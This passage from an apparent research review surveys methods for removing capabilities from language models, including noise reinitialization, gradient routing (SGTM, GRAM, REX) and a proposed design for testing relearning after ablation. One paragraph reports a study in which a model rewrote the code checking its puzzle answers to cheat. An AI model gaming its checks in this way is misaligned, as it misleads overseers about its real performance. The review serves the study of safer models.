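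None of these papers measured both relearning and general learning in one model after adding noise. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a method, developed for a different question, that can separate them. The researchers rewarded copies of a language model for giving a particular sequence of two answers, then trained the copies, in separate runs, towards that sequence, its reverse, and two sequences that had never earned a reward. Relearning could explain faster progress on the first sequence but not on the last two. A similar comparison between Korean and an unfamiliar language, at several values of α, would test whether noise destroys the trace or slows learning generally.

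### Partial reinitialization at every step

Damage can also be part of the unlearning itself. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, partly reinitialize the weights at every training step:

θ ← kθ + (1 − k)N − η∇L_retain + cη∇L_forget

k is the share of each weight that is kept at each step. (Tran and Woo call it α, but it corresponds to 1 − α in UNDO.) N is a new random draw each time, η is the step size, and c sets how strongly the method increases the loss on the forget set. With c = 0, the method uses only the retain set and the noise.

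If k is 0.98 and the gradients are ignored, repeated mixing leaves only 13 percent of an original weight after 100 steps. Because independent random draws partly cancel, the accumulated noise settles at √((1 − k)/(1 + k)) times the usual initial scale, or about 0.1 when k is 0.98. The process is therefore mostly gradual shrinking, much like UNDO with a small β, whereas Tran and Woo expect it to leave weights distributed like freshly initialized ones.

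Tran and Woo measure success by "relearning convergence delay". At each step of relearning, they subtract the lowest error the model could reach from its error on the forgotten data, then add up the differences. A model that relearns slowly has a long delay, but so does one that starts with a very high error and recovers quickly.

Their argument for adding noise comes from a bound on this delay. For a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and plain gradient descent with a suitable step size, the delay is at most

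κ × (starting loss − lowest possible loss)

where κ is the condition number, the steepest curvature of the loss surface divided by the flattest. Tran and Woo argue that reinitialization increases κ. But a higher upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay, and the loss surface of a deep network isn't convex. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

In image classifiers, the versions with noise had long delays and accuracy close to that of a model retrained without the forgotten images. When the researchers removed a random 30 percent of one training set, the version with noise alone got 50.8 percent of the forgotten images right, compared with 47.0 percent for the retrained model. On test images, the version with noise alone scored 54.0 percent and the retrained model scored 54.6 percent. Adding gradient ascent on the forget set did not improve the results further.

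By contrast, Stable Diffusion models, which generate images from text, relearned slightly faster with added noise. Tran and Woo added noise to two existing methods for removing nudity, ESD and SalUn. The noise roughly halved the models' nudity scores, from 0.413 to 0.224 with ESD and from 0.500 to 0.272 with SalUn. But the relearning delay also fell, from 538.0 to 524.1 with ESD and from 530.4 to 525.4 with SalUn.

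Tran and Woo attribute this reversal to the Adam optimizer, which they used because plain gradient descent could not train Stable Diffusion. Alternatively, the noise may have sped up relearning by restoring plasticity more than it slowed relearning by removing traces of the capability. The differences are only 2.6 and 0.9 percent, and without a control skill they can't establish the cause. But they show that a capability can be better hidden after noise without being slower to relearn.

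### How far the weights move and which ones

If noise works by moving the model away from its original weights, the distance moved might predict how well the model resists relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this in their image classifiers. They measured distance as ‖θ_u − θ_0‖, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the unlearned weights θ_u and the original weights θ_0. Methods that moved the weights further generally made the models more resistant to relearning.

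They also tested linear mode connectivity, which describes whether a network keeps working along a straight line between two sets of weights. They evaluated (1 − t)θ_0 + tθ_u for t between 0 and 1. A sharp drop in accuracy partway along the line is called a barrier. They found a barrier between the original network and the filtered network, but not between the original and a network treated with SCRUB, which relearned easily. A method designed to create a barrier resisted relearning less well than two methods that moved the weights further, so the researchers considered distance the more reliable predictor.

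One of those two methods, Weight Distortion, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to all the weights, without shrinking them, and then fine-tunes on the retain set. After one pass of repair, the network recognized 43.5 percent of the forgotten airplanes, and ten more passes through the retained images raised this to only 61.1 percent. With the method based on weight decay, the network still recognized 100 percent of them after one pass. However, accuracy on test images after relearning was lower with Weight Distortion (90.1 percent) than with weight decay (93.7 percent).

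The other method, which directly rewards distance from the original weights, resisted relearning well in the 18-layer network but failed in a 34-layer one. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the settings from the smaller network and suspect they were unsuitable for the larger one.

The distance the weights move can't by itself explain resistance. Shuffling a layer's units together with their connections could move the weights a long way and leave every trace intact. Random changes can also move them far without removing much. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. This moved the weights a distance of 404 but lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous computer security only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent. A pruning method that moved the weights by 443 lowered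 accuracy to 42.9 percent.

The noise typically changed each of about 10 billion weights by 0.004. Pruning moved the weights a similar total distance but changed only about 3 percent of them, by roughly 0.025 each. This experiment doesn't contradict UNDO, because the noise was weak and the researchers neither suppressed the knowledge first nor distilled a suppressed model into the damaged one.

To measure which weights changed, Chen and colleagues propose the forget–retain alignment gap. They score every weight W for its importance to the forget and retain data:

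F = |W| · f/(r + ε) and R = |W| · r/(f + ε)

Here f and r are the average strengths of the weight's input signal on the two kinds of data, and ε is a small constant, as in Pochinkov and Schoots's ranking of units. If D contains the squared change in each weight, the gap is cos(F, D) − cos(R, D). Each cosine is high when the largest changes are in the most important weights.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an input strength of 4 on Korean and 1 on English, and the second has the reverse. The first weight's importance score is then about 4 for Korean and 0.25 for English, and the second weight's scores are the reverse. Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.94. Changing both by the same amount gives a gap of zero, even though the weights have moved further overall.

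The gap should predict resistance because fine-tuning on English can't reverse a change to a weight whose input is inactive on English text. The argument is weaker when the fine-tuning data include Korean, which activates the input again.

Even in that harder case, the gap predicted relearning better than distance. Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, which five removal methods had produced from language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on both forgotten and retained facts about invented authors. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less. The correlation was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. Without the models produced by the researchers' own pruning method, it was −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance. Linear mode connectivity barely helped predict relearning because most of the models had no barrier.

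The gap separates pruning from methods that change most weights slightly much better than it ranks those methods against each other. The comparison also left out UNDO and the methods of Siddiqui and colleagues. UNDO's uniform shrinking affects a model's English and Korean weights alike, so its gap should be close to zero, yet UNDO can slow relearning considerably. A large gap therefore doesn't seem necessary for resistance. UNDO can damage all the weights because it uses so much compute for repair, so a developer with less compute has more reason to choose carefully which weights to damage.

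Chen and colleagues' pruning method zeroes individual feed-forward weights that are large, important for the forget set and unimportant for the retain set. At about equal general ability, it moved the 1-billion-parameter model a shorter distance than Pochinkov and Schoots's method did (81 against 121), and the model recovered less of the forgotten material.

These experiments also compare pruned models with filtered ones, which the earlier retraining experiments on ablated networks did not. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model after a tenth of the invented authors were removed. Extraction strength is 0 when a model can't complete any of an answer and approaches 1 when it can reproduce the answer from the question alone. The last column gives results for a method that pushes internal activations in a random direction.

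| Passes of relearning | Filtered model | Pruned model | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.999 |

The pruned model started level with the filtered one but recovered about as much in one pass as the filtered model learned in five, which is roughly 80 percent less training. The most likely cause is a residual trace of the removed capability. The pruned model was probably not a better learner in general, since it did worse than the filtered one on retained material before relearning (0.405 against 0.593), but only a comparison on a control skill could settle this. If the zeroed weights remained trainable, some of the recovery may also have come from the removed connections growing back.

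## Confining a capability to one part and deleting that part

Ordinary training spreads a capability across weights that other skills also use, so deleting it afterwards tends to leave some of it behind. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, tries to prevent this. The developer reserves a small part of the network before training, lets only that part learn from the forget set, and deletes that part at the end. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and compared how well models trained with it and models trained on filtered data resist relearning.

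### Which weights each kind of text can change

In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target capability. In each of the model's 12 layers, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units and 1 of the 32 attention heads for Spanish. They then divided the text into three groups and trained on each group differently.

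| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled English | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

For labelled Spanish text, the training code computes every gradient, then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero before the optimizer uses them. Those weights still help process Spanish but can't learn from it. For labelled English text, the code temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

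The original version by Cloud and others masked the gradients of activations instead of weights. This blocks the error signal at an unreserved unit, which changes the gradients in earlier layers, but still allows the unit's outgoing weights to be updated. SGTM avoids both problems.

In the bilingual experiment, the researchers made an exception for the embeddings and let them learn from both languages, because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't. Zeroing the reserved weights therefore left the Spanish embeddings in place. These embeddings could have made Spanish easier to relearn, but the researchers tested relearning on a different model.

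### Unlabelled text and leakage

A model trained on filtered data still learns from any forget data that the filter misses. SGTM is less sensitive to missing labels because unlabelled Spanish text tends to train the reserved weights anyway. Once labelled text has taught the reserved units some Spanish, they respond strongly to unlabelled Spanish text too, so they receive larger updates from it.

Suppose a reserved unit has an activation of 2 on a Spanish sentence, an ordinary unit has an activation of 0.5, and both feed the same output. Each outgoing weight's gradient is proportional to its unit's activation, so plain gradient descent changes the reserved unit's weight four times as much. Multiplying that change by the activation gives its effect on the output, so the reserved unit corrects 16 times as much of the error as the ordinary unit, which leaves less error for the ordinary unit to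 learn from.

Cloud and others call this effect absorption. To look for it, Shilov and colleagues turned off all the masks in a trained model and measured the gradients from each language, relative to weight size. Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, and English text mostly updated the others. But the unreserved weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the gradients' direction also matters, because the model learned very little Spanish outside the reserved part.

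They call the Spanish that reaches the other weights leakage. To measure it, they find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need, in addition to all the English text, to match the ablated model's loss on Spanish. They divide that number by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the ablated model saw. In one run, the ablated model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and matched the Spanish loss of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

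Low leakage doesn't guarantee slow relearning. The researchers measured leakage from the loss right after ablation, and like other tests of a model's output, this can miss a skill that is still largely intact. In their other experiments, they adjusted the final scores to correct for tokens with extremely low probabilities, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage.

### Relearning biology

The relearning test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens according to Wikipedia's topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units and 1 of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology. They treated 90 percent of the articles on other subjects as unlabelled, since these can still contain some biology.

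They compared this model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also took an ordinary model trained on all the data and applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's activations on the forget set in a random direction.

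The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal amounts of biology and other text, until its loss on biology matched that of the ordinary model. The SGTM model took 350 steps, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the RMU model only 50. The RMU model therefore needed about 85 percent fewer steps than the weakly filtered model, while the SGTM model needed slightly more. The 350 steps used about 92 million biology tokens, equal to two thirds of the biology in the original training data. All four results are multiples of 25 steps, so the gap between 325 and 350 may be a single measurement interval.

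The SGTM model was also slightly worse than the filtered models on general text, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its general loss, taken at step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. The SGTM model still needed about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its weaker general performance may explain the 25-step difference, but not the much larger gap with RMU.

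This comparison is an imperfect control because the earlier checkpoints came from before the training step size had finished falling, which can affect how easily a model changes. Models with the same general loss can also differ in plasticity, and the researchers didn't measure how fast these models learned a control skill. The SGTM model's biology loss initially fell faster than the matched weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially.

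The SGTM model may also resist relearning because it never learned much biology. Even before the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less compute. The reserved part was small, and the rest of the network could not adapt to support it. The experiment is closer to data filtering than to removing a well-developed capability.

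In another version, the researchers reserved 256 units and let biology text also update the embeddings and the feed-forward layers' output weights. This model learned biology much better. Its loss on biology was equivalent to a 30 percent cut in compute before ablation and an 88 percent cut afterwards, compared with about 95 percent for filtering. The researchers did not test how fast this version relearned biology. That test would reveal more about removal, because the model had more biology knowledge to remove and more shared weights that could retain some of it.

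### Whether the emptied units could have helped

The biology experiment comes close to directly testing whether freed capacity helps a model relearn what was removed, because the SGTM model had emptied units and the filtered models had none. If emptied units made a removed capability easier to relearn, the SGTM model should have relearned biology faster than the filtered models, but it did not. The RMU model had no emptied units either, yet it recovered seven times as fast as the SGTM model, probably because it had kept some of what it learned in earlier training.

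But the emptied units were probably unusable. Shilov and colleagues zeroed the reserved units' incoming weights, constant terms and outgoing weights, along with the query, key, value and output weights of the reserved heads. Gradient descent usually can't revive units and heads whose input and output weights are all zero, although leftover momentum could. Shilov and colleagues do not say whether these weights received any gradient during relearning.

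The freed capacity was also small, at 1.6 percent of the feed-forward units and 3 percent of the heads, so its effect might have been too small to detect even if the units had been trainable. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that dead units don't speed up relearning, but it doesn't show whether usable ones would. A better test would be to reinitialize the emptied units and repeat the fine-tuning.

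### A separate module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add new units for the target capability instead of reserving existing ones. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), places a small module for each target domain next to the ordinary feed-forward network, called the core, in every layer. The layer's output is

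h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. A developer can train one model and switch on different modules for different users, such as a virology module for vaccine researchers.

In GRAM, text from a target domain always updates that domain's module. It also updates the shared weights, which include the core, attention and embeddings, with a set probability, usually 0.3 or 0.5. By design, then, some of the target capability enters the weights that remain when the module is switched off. A module that is switched off has no effect on the output and gets no gradient, so it can't provide capacity for relearning.

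Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on a 26-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 on a topic means the model's loss matches that of an ordinary model after 80 percent of its training. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic. In the table, "adapters" means training a model on the core topics alone, then adding a low-rank adapter for each of the other four. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

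| Method | Core topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| Adapters | 0.841 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

GRAM and filtering both recovered by about 0.09, while MaxEnt recovered almost completely. But the filtered models reached 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, which suggests that the topics have a lot in common. This leaves little room for GRAM to differ from filtering.

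A further experiment shows more clearly that the shared weights can retain some of a removed capability. The researchers varied the probability that text from a target domain updates those weights and kept the modules the same size. At a probability of 0, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69 after ablation and 0.78 after fine-tuning. At a probability of 1, it was 0.89 and 0.97. The ablation switched off the same modules each time, so the difference must come from what the remaining weights had learned. Stricter isolation also reduced performance on other topics. At a probability of 0, the ratio was 0.90 on core topics and 0.88 on retained ones, compared with 0.97 and 1.04 at a probability of 1.

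GRAM also worked on more realistic subjects. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and much better than MaxEnt. This attack was mild, however, as the Wikipedia models needed 92 million tokens to recover fully.

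GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the larger models resisted relearning better. The researchers note that part of this improvement comes from the test, which used the same amount of fine-tuning data for every model. That amount was a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data.

GRAM's advantage was clearest when half the training text had no labels. In 400-million-parameter models, its compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods treat unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights learn from any target material in it. GRAM switches on all the modules for unlabelled text, and the researchers think absorption then draws target material into the right module. They have not tested that explanation directly, and the 0.60 was measured before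 any relearning.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues instead try to move knowledge that a trained model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token.

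REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. It adds copies of them to the layer and weakens the originals by multiplying their weights by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. During further training, hazardous text can update only the added experts, while general text can use and update only the original ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the added experts. The developer then deletes these experts and applies a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

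Jin and colleagues tested three open models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25 percent. To see whether the knowledge would return, they trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science sections removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
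|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after instruction training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Instruction training before the final deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU alone, after instruction training | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

When the researchers trained the three models after deleting the experts, two returned almost exactly to their accuracy before RMU. Instruction training seems to have undone the RMU cleanup without restoring what the deletion had removed. In Gemma 4, part of the cleanup lasted. Freed capacity can't explain the return, because REX deletes whole experts and leaves no empty units. The training data had no life-science sections, so the more likely cause is the repair of more general damage, as Sondej and Yang propose.

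The deletion itself removed specific knowledge. Intern-S2's accuracy was 64.3 percent after the researchers deleted the added experts, but stayed at about 79 percent when they instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts. Deletion and RMU also did some damage to neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, the broad test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent after both steps. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for more than half of the decrease.

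Qwen3.5's accuracy of 42.8 percent depends on an extra step. After the cleanup, the researchers put the added experts back, did the instruction training, and then deleted the experts again. They argue that the router sends biology-related tokens to these experts, so deleting them also removes whatever they relearned. The added experts may also have already supplied the missing knowledge, so that training did less to restore it in the remaining weights. With the experts back in place, Qwen3.5 answered 80.8 percent of the questions correctly before the instruction training began.

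Someone who downloads the released model can't use this extra step, because they don't have the added experts. For them, the 63.0 percent figure is probably a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning would do. None of these figures measures resistance to someone who deliberately trains the model on biology. There is also no filtered model to compare with, because training one this size from scratch would be very expensive.

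### Costs and limits

Shilov and colleagues estimate that the Wikipedia model trained with SGTM had the same loss on general text as an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less compute. On subjects close to biology, the equivalent reduction was 38 percent, compared with 7 percent for the weak filter and 67 percent for the strict one. GRAM can replace several filtered models with a single training run, so a developer who needs five sets of capabilities would use about a fifth of the compute that filtering requires.

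The strongest evidence on relearning comes from small models and stand-in topics, such as Wikipedia biology in place of weapons knowledge. Loss on text also doesn't directly measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation that GRAM creates.

Gradient routing can work in larger models when the target is a behaviour learned late in training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles that it could cheat on by rewriting the code that checked its answers. They directed updates from detected cheating into a removable adapter. The model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts before they removed the adapter and on almost none afterwards. These figures show that the cheating was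 confined to the adapter, but they don't measure how quickly the model would learn to cheat again.

The developer usually has to choose the target in advance. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) face this problem with models that recognize people across different cameras. Their method keeps the core weights from learning from images of people who have asked for deletion, and a switch turns off the part that did learn from them after training. The switch doesn't help if someone else asks for deletion later, because the core weights have already learned from that person's images. They also warn that data can affect a model without any gradient, for instance through the running averages that some normalization layers store.

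REX only partly relaxes this requirement. When Jin and colleagues applied only SGTM's rule for hazardous text to the expanded Intern-S2 model, accuracy after deletion was still 68.4 percent. Masking gradients keeps further training from adding knowledge of the target to the original weights, but it doesn't remove the knowledge already there. UNDO can also remove a capability chosen after training, but it needs much more compute. Some capabilities may be impossible to confine at any stage, because the same knowledge supports both the target and skills that the developer wants to keep.

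## How to test whether an ablated network regrows a capability

No experiment seems to have compared an ablated network with a filtered one on both the removed capability and a control skill. The design proposed below would do that. Researchers have already used most of its parts separately, and their results suggest how to carry it out.

The target capability should be harmless, so that researchers can train models on it freely and publish the results. Lee and colleagues used Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. Thai could be the control skill for Korean, and the control for multiplication could be an invented operation that is about as hard for a filtered model.

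The model should learn the target capability during its original training, not in later fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, during unlearning, models that handle both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than knowledge added by fine-tuning. Removal could therefore look more thorough if the test uses a recently added capability.

### The models to compare

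The experiment starts with a bilingual model trained on English and Korean, and a filtered model trained on the same English plus enough extra English to match the bilingual model's token count. (Replacing the extra English with a third language would also control for practice at learning languages.) The researchers rank the bilingual model's units by their importance for Korean relative to English, zero the weights into and out of the top-ranked units, and retrain the model on English to repair the damage. A mask keeps the emptied units, or slots, at zero during this repair, because the retraining might otherwise fill them before the test begins. The intact filtered model gets the same English retraining.

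| Model | Slots during the test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual, Korean units ablated | Masked | Relearning by the surviving network alone |
| Bilingual, Korean units ablated | Zeroed but trainable | Relearning under ordinary fine-tuning |
| Bilingual, Korean units ablated | Reinitialized | Relearning with usable empty units |
| Bilingual, random units ablated | Masked | General effects of losing that many units |
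| Filtered | None | First learning with a full network |
| Filtered, same ablation | Masked in one copy, reinitialized in another | First learning with the same number of usable units |

The most important comparison is between the ablated bilingual model and the ablated filtered model, both with their slots masked. They have the same number of usable units but were trained differently, so a difference in how fast they learn Korean should come from their earlier training. That training could have left a trace of Korean or changed the model's general learning ability, and the control skill helps to tell which.

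A filtered model has no Korean units to ablate, and its units don't correspond one to one with those of the bilingual model. The researchers should therefore rank its units by the same rule and remove as many from each layer as they removed from the bilingual model. Two papers on image models offer a precedent. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) compares unlearned and pruned networks with one retrained without the forget set and then pruned. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) uses a similar standard.

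Comparing a network whose ablated slots stay masked with one whose slots are reinitialized measures the effect of freed capacity. The reinitialized weights should be newly drawn at random. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* also tests restoring pruned weights to the values they had before training. That would be riskier in this experiment, because the surviving weights developed alongside units that started from those values and might push the restored units back to their old function.

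The model with zeroed but trainable slots is partly a check on the code. Ordinary gradient descent with a new optimizer can't revive those slots, so this model should relearn at the same speed as the masked one. A clear difference would suggest that some weights were not zeroed or that the optimizer kept its old momentum.

The model with random units ablated will probably keep much of its Korean, so it is of little use for measuring relearning. It shows whether the chosen units matter especially for Korean, and how much losing any units slows the learning of Thai. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compared selected and random neurons in this way for grammar. Disabling 5,228 selected neurons, about 1.1 percent of the total, changed the grammatical category of the model's next word in 41.2 percent of cases on average. Disabling the same number of neurons in each layer, chosen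 at random, changed it in about 3.6 percent. A single random draw might include important units by chance, so *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) repeats its random ablations with five seeds.

The filtered models also need several seeds, because two networks trained on the same data differ by chance. For this reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the standard for unlearning as a distribution of retrained models instead of a single one.

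### Three kinds of training

The researchers train separate copies of each model on Korean, Thai and English, with a new optimizer each time. The English copies test whether Korean returns without any Korean data. Korean loss may fall a little even in a filtered model, so the test is whether the ablated model ends up better at Korean than the filtered one.

Several groups have run versions of this test on unlearned language models. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) retrains three models on retained material alone and checks whether the forgotten knowledge comes back. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found that 200 training steps on Wikipedia text restored hazardous biology knowledge to its original level in models unlearned with two existing methods. Their own method resisted this retraining better but failed when they trained on related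 biology papers.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the unlearned models and the filtered model in the same way, on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then test them on questions about the others. An answer counts as revived if its overlap with the correct answer was less than half of the original model's score before retraining and at least half afterwards. The "excess revival" is the unlearned model's revival rate minus the filtered model's. If 30 percent of answers revived in an unlearned model and 8 percent in the filtered one, the excess would be 22 percentage points.

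Song and colleagues also tried to predict recovery without retraining. They decoded the inner layers of 398 unlearned models to see whether forgotten names were still available there. The score predicted which models would recover faster, but not which facts would return. When they trained a model to lower its score, it later recovered more of the forgotten knowledge. Such a score could help choose models for the relearning test but couldn't replace the test.

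### Measuring how fast a model learns

The main measure, T, is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a fixed loss on unseen text. The researchers should set this loss in advance, at a level that every model can reach. It should be well below the loss of a model that predicts Korean tokens only from how often each one occurs, because any network can learn those frequencies quickly. A second, stricter threshold would show whether the result depends on the choice of threshold.

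The area under the loss curve needs no threshold. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used it for their Vietnamese probe and measured the loss every 95 steps. An ablated model may regain much of its Korean within a few hundred steps, so the loss should be measured more often at the start. Like Tran and Woo's relearning delay, the area is large for a model that starts with a very high loss, so researchers should publish the curves as well.

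Each model needs its own search over learning rates (step sizes). T should be the lowest number of tokens found at any learning rate, which is the worst case for a developer who wants the capability to stay removed. The same search must cover the filtered model and the control skill, or the comparison will favour whichever model got the most tuning.

With seven models, three kinds of data, six learning rates and three seeds, the design requires 378 training runs. At 100 million tokens each, the runs would use 37.8 billion tokens, about as many as it would take to train 19 bilingual models like Lee and colleagues' from scratch.

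### A ratio that corrects for general learning ability

The proposed summary of the results is

[T_filtered(target) / T_ablated(target)] ÷ [T_filtered(control) / T_ablated(control)]

The score is the ablated model's learning speed on the target capability relative to the filtered model's, divided by the same ratio for the control skill. A score of 1 means that the ablated model has no advantage specific to the target. Both models should have the same number of units masked.

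In an invented example, the filtered model needs 100 million tokens to learn Korean and the ablated model needs 50 million, so the ablated model is twice as fast. For Thai, the filtered model needs 80 million tokens and the ablated model 64 million, so the ablated model is 1.25 times as fast. The ratio of the two speedups is 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. If the ablated model were only a faster learner in general, it would need 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 million tokens for Korean. It needs 30 million fewer, which suggests that a trace of Korean remains.

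The ratio combines four measurements, so if each T has an independent error of 10 percent, the ratio has an error of about 20 percent. A ratio of 1.6 would then be fairly good evidence of a trace, while 1.1 would be weak evidence.

The two skills need not take the same number of tokens to learn, because the ratio compares the time for each skill with the filtered model's time for that skill. But the ratio is valid only if a change in general learning ability speeds up or slows down both skills by the same factor. This may be false if, for example, Korean depends more on the embeddings and Thai more on the later layers, even if the filtered model learns both in the same time.

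The researchers could swap the languages by training a second bilingual model on English and Thai, ablating its Thai units, and using Korean as the control. Suppose the ratio is 1.8 when Korean is the target and 1.25 when Thai is. If general changes affect Korean more strongly than Thai, they raise the Korean ratio and lower the Thai ratio by the same factor. The geometric mean, √(1.8 × 1.25) = 1.5, cancels this factor and estimates the average effect of having learned the target before.

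### Separating freed capacity from a trace

Masking the slots keeps the emptied units from contributing, so the ratio measures the trace in the surviving weights. Reinitializing the slots then shows what the freed capacity adds. The table continues the invented example, with the masked filtered model (100 million tokens for Korean, 80 million for Thai) as the reference in every row.

| Slots in the ablated model | Korean, million tokens | Thai, million tokens | Ratio |
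|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 50 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Reinitialized, equal benefit | 45 | 57.6 | 1.6 |
| Reinitialized, greater benefit for Korean | 36 | 57.6 | 2.0 |

If opening the slots saves 10 percent of the tokens for both languages, the ratio of Thai to Korean tokens stays at 1.6, and the freed capacity helps the model learn without favouring the removed capability. If it saves 28 percent for Korean but only 10 percent for Thai, the ratio rises to 2.0, and the surviving structure may be directing the empty units back towards Korean.

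The saving might also be larger for Korean because Korean needs more capacity than Thai. The filtered model with reinitialized slots tests this, because it has no trace of Korean to direct the units. If opening its slots also saves 28 percent on Korean and 10 percent on Thai, the difference comes from the languages. If it saves 10 percent on both, a trace better explains the ablated model's larger saving on Korean.

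Masked and reinitialized slots might also give the same result for both languages because the model had plenty of spare capacity. The researchers could repeat the comparison with a narrower network, where the emptied units would make up more of the spare capacity.

### Ablating the same slots again

Faster learning with open slots doesn't prove that the network relearned Korean in those slots. To test this, the researchers can zero the slots again after relearning, as Miao and Dobs did with face and object filters, and measure how much the loss on Korean rises.

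The rise in Korean loss after zeroing the slots needs two comparisons. Zeroing the same number of random units in the same layers shows how much damage any ablation of that size does. Zeroing the slots in the copy that learned Thai shows whether they took up whatever the model was learning. Suppose zeroing the slots raises the Korean loss by 0.6 and zeroing random units raises it by 0.2. If the Thai loss rises by the same amounts in the Thai copy, the slots are useful new capacity with no special link to Korean. If zeroing the slots raises the Thai loss by only 0.25, they have taken up Korean more than Thai. Self-repair can hide some of a unit's contribution, so a small rise doesn't prove that the slots were doing nothing.

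McKinney and colleagues ran a related test on unlearning that changes many weights instead of ablating units. They recorded the difference between a model's weights before and after unlearning, then added it again after fine-tuning. This lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions even when the fine-tuning data came from the forget set, so the knowledge still depended partly on weights that the same change could disrupt. However, their method section describes fine-tuning the original model, while their results describe fine-tuning the unlearned one, so it is unclear whether the model had lost the knowledge and relearned it.

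### When the target is a set of facts

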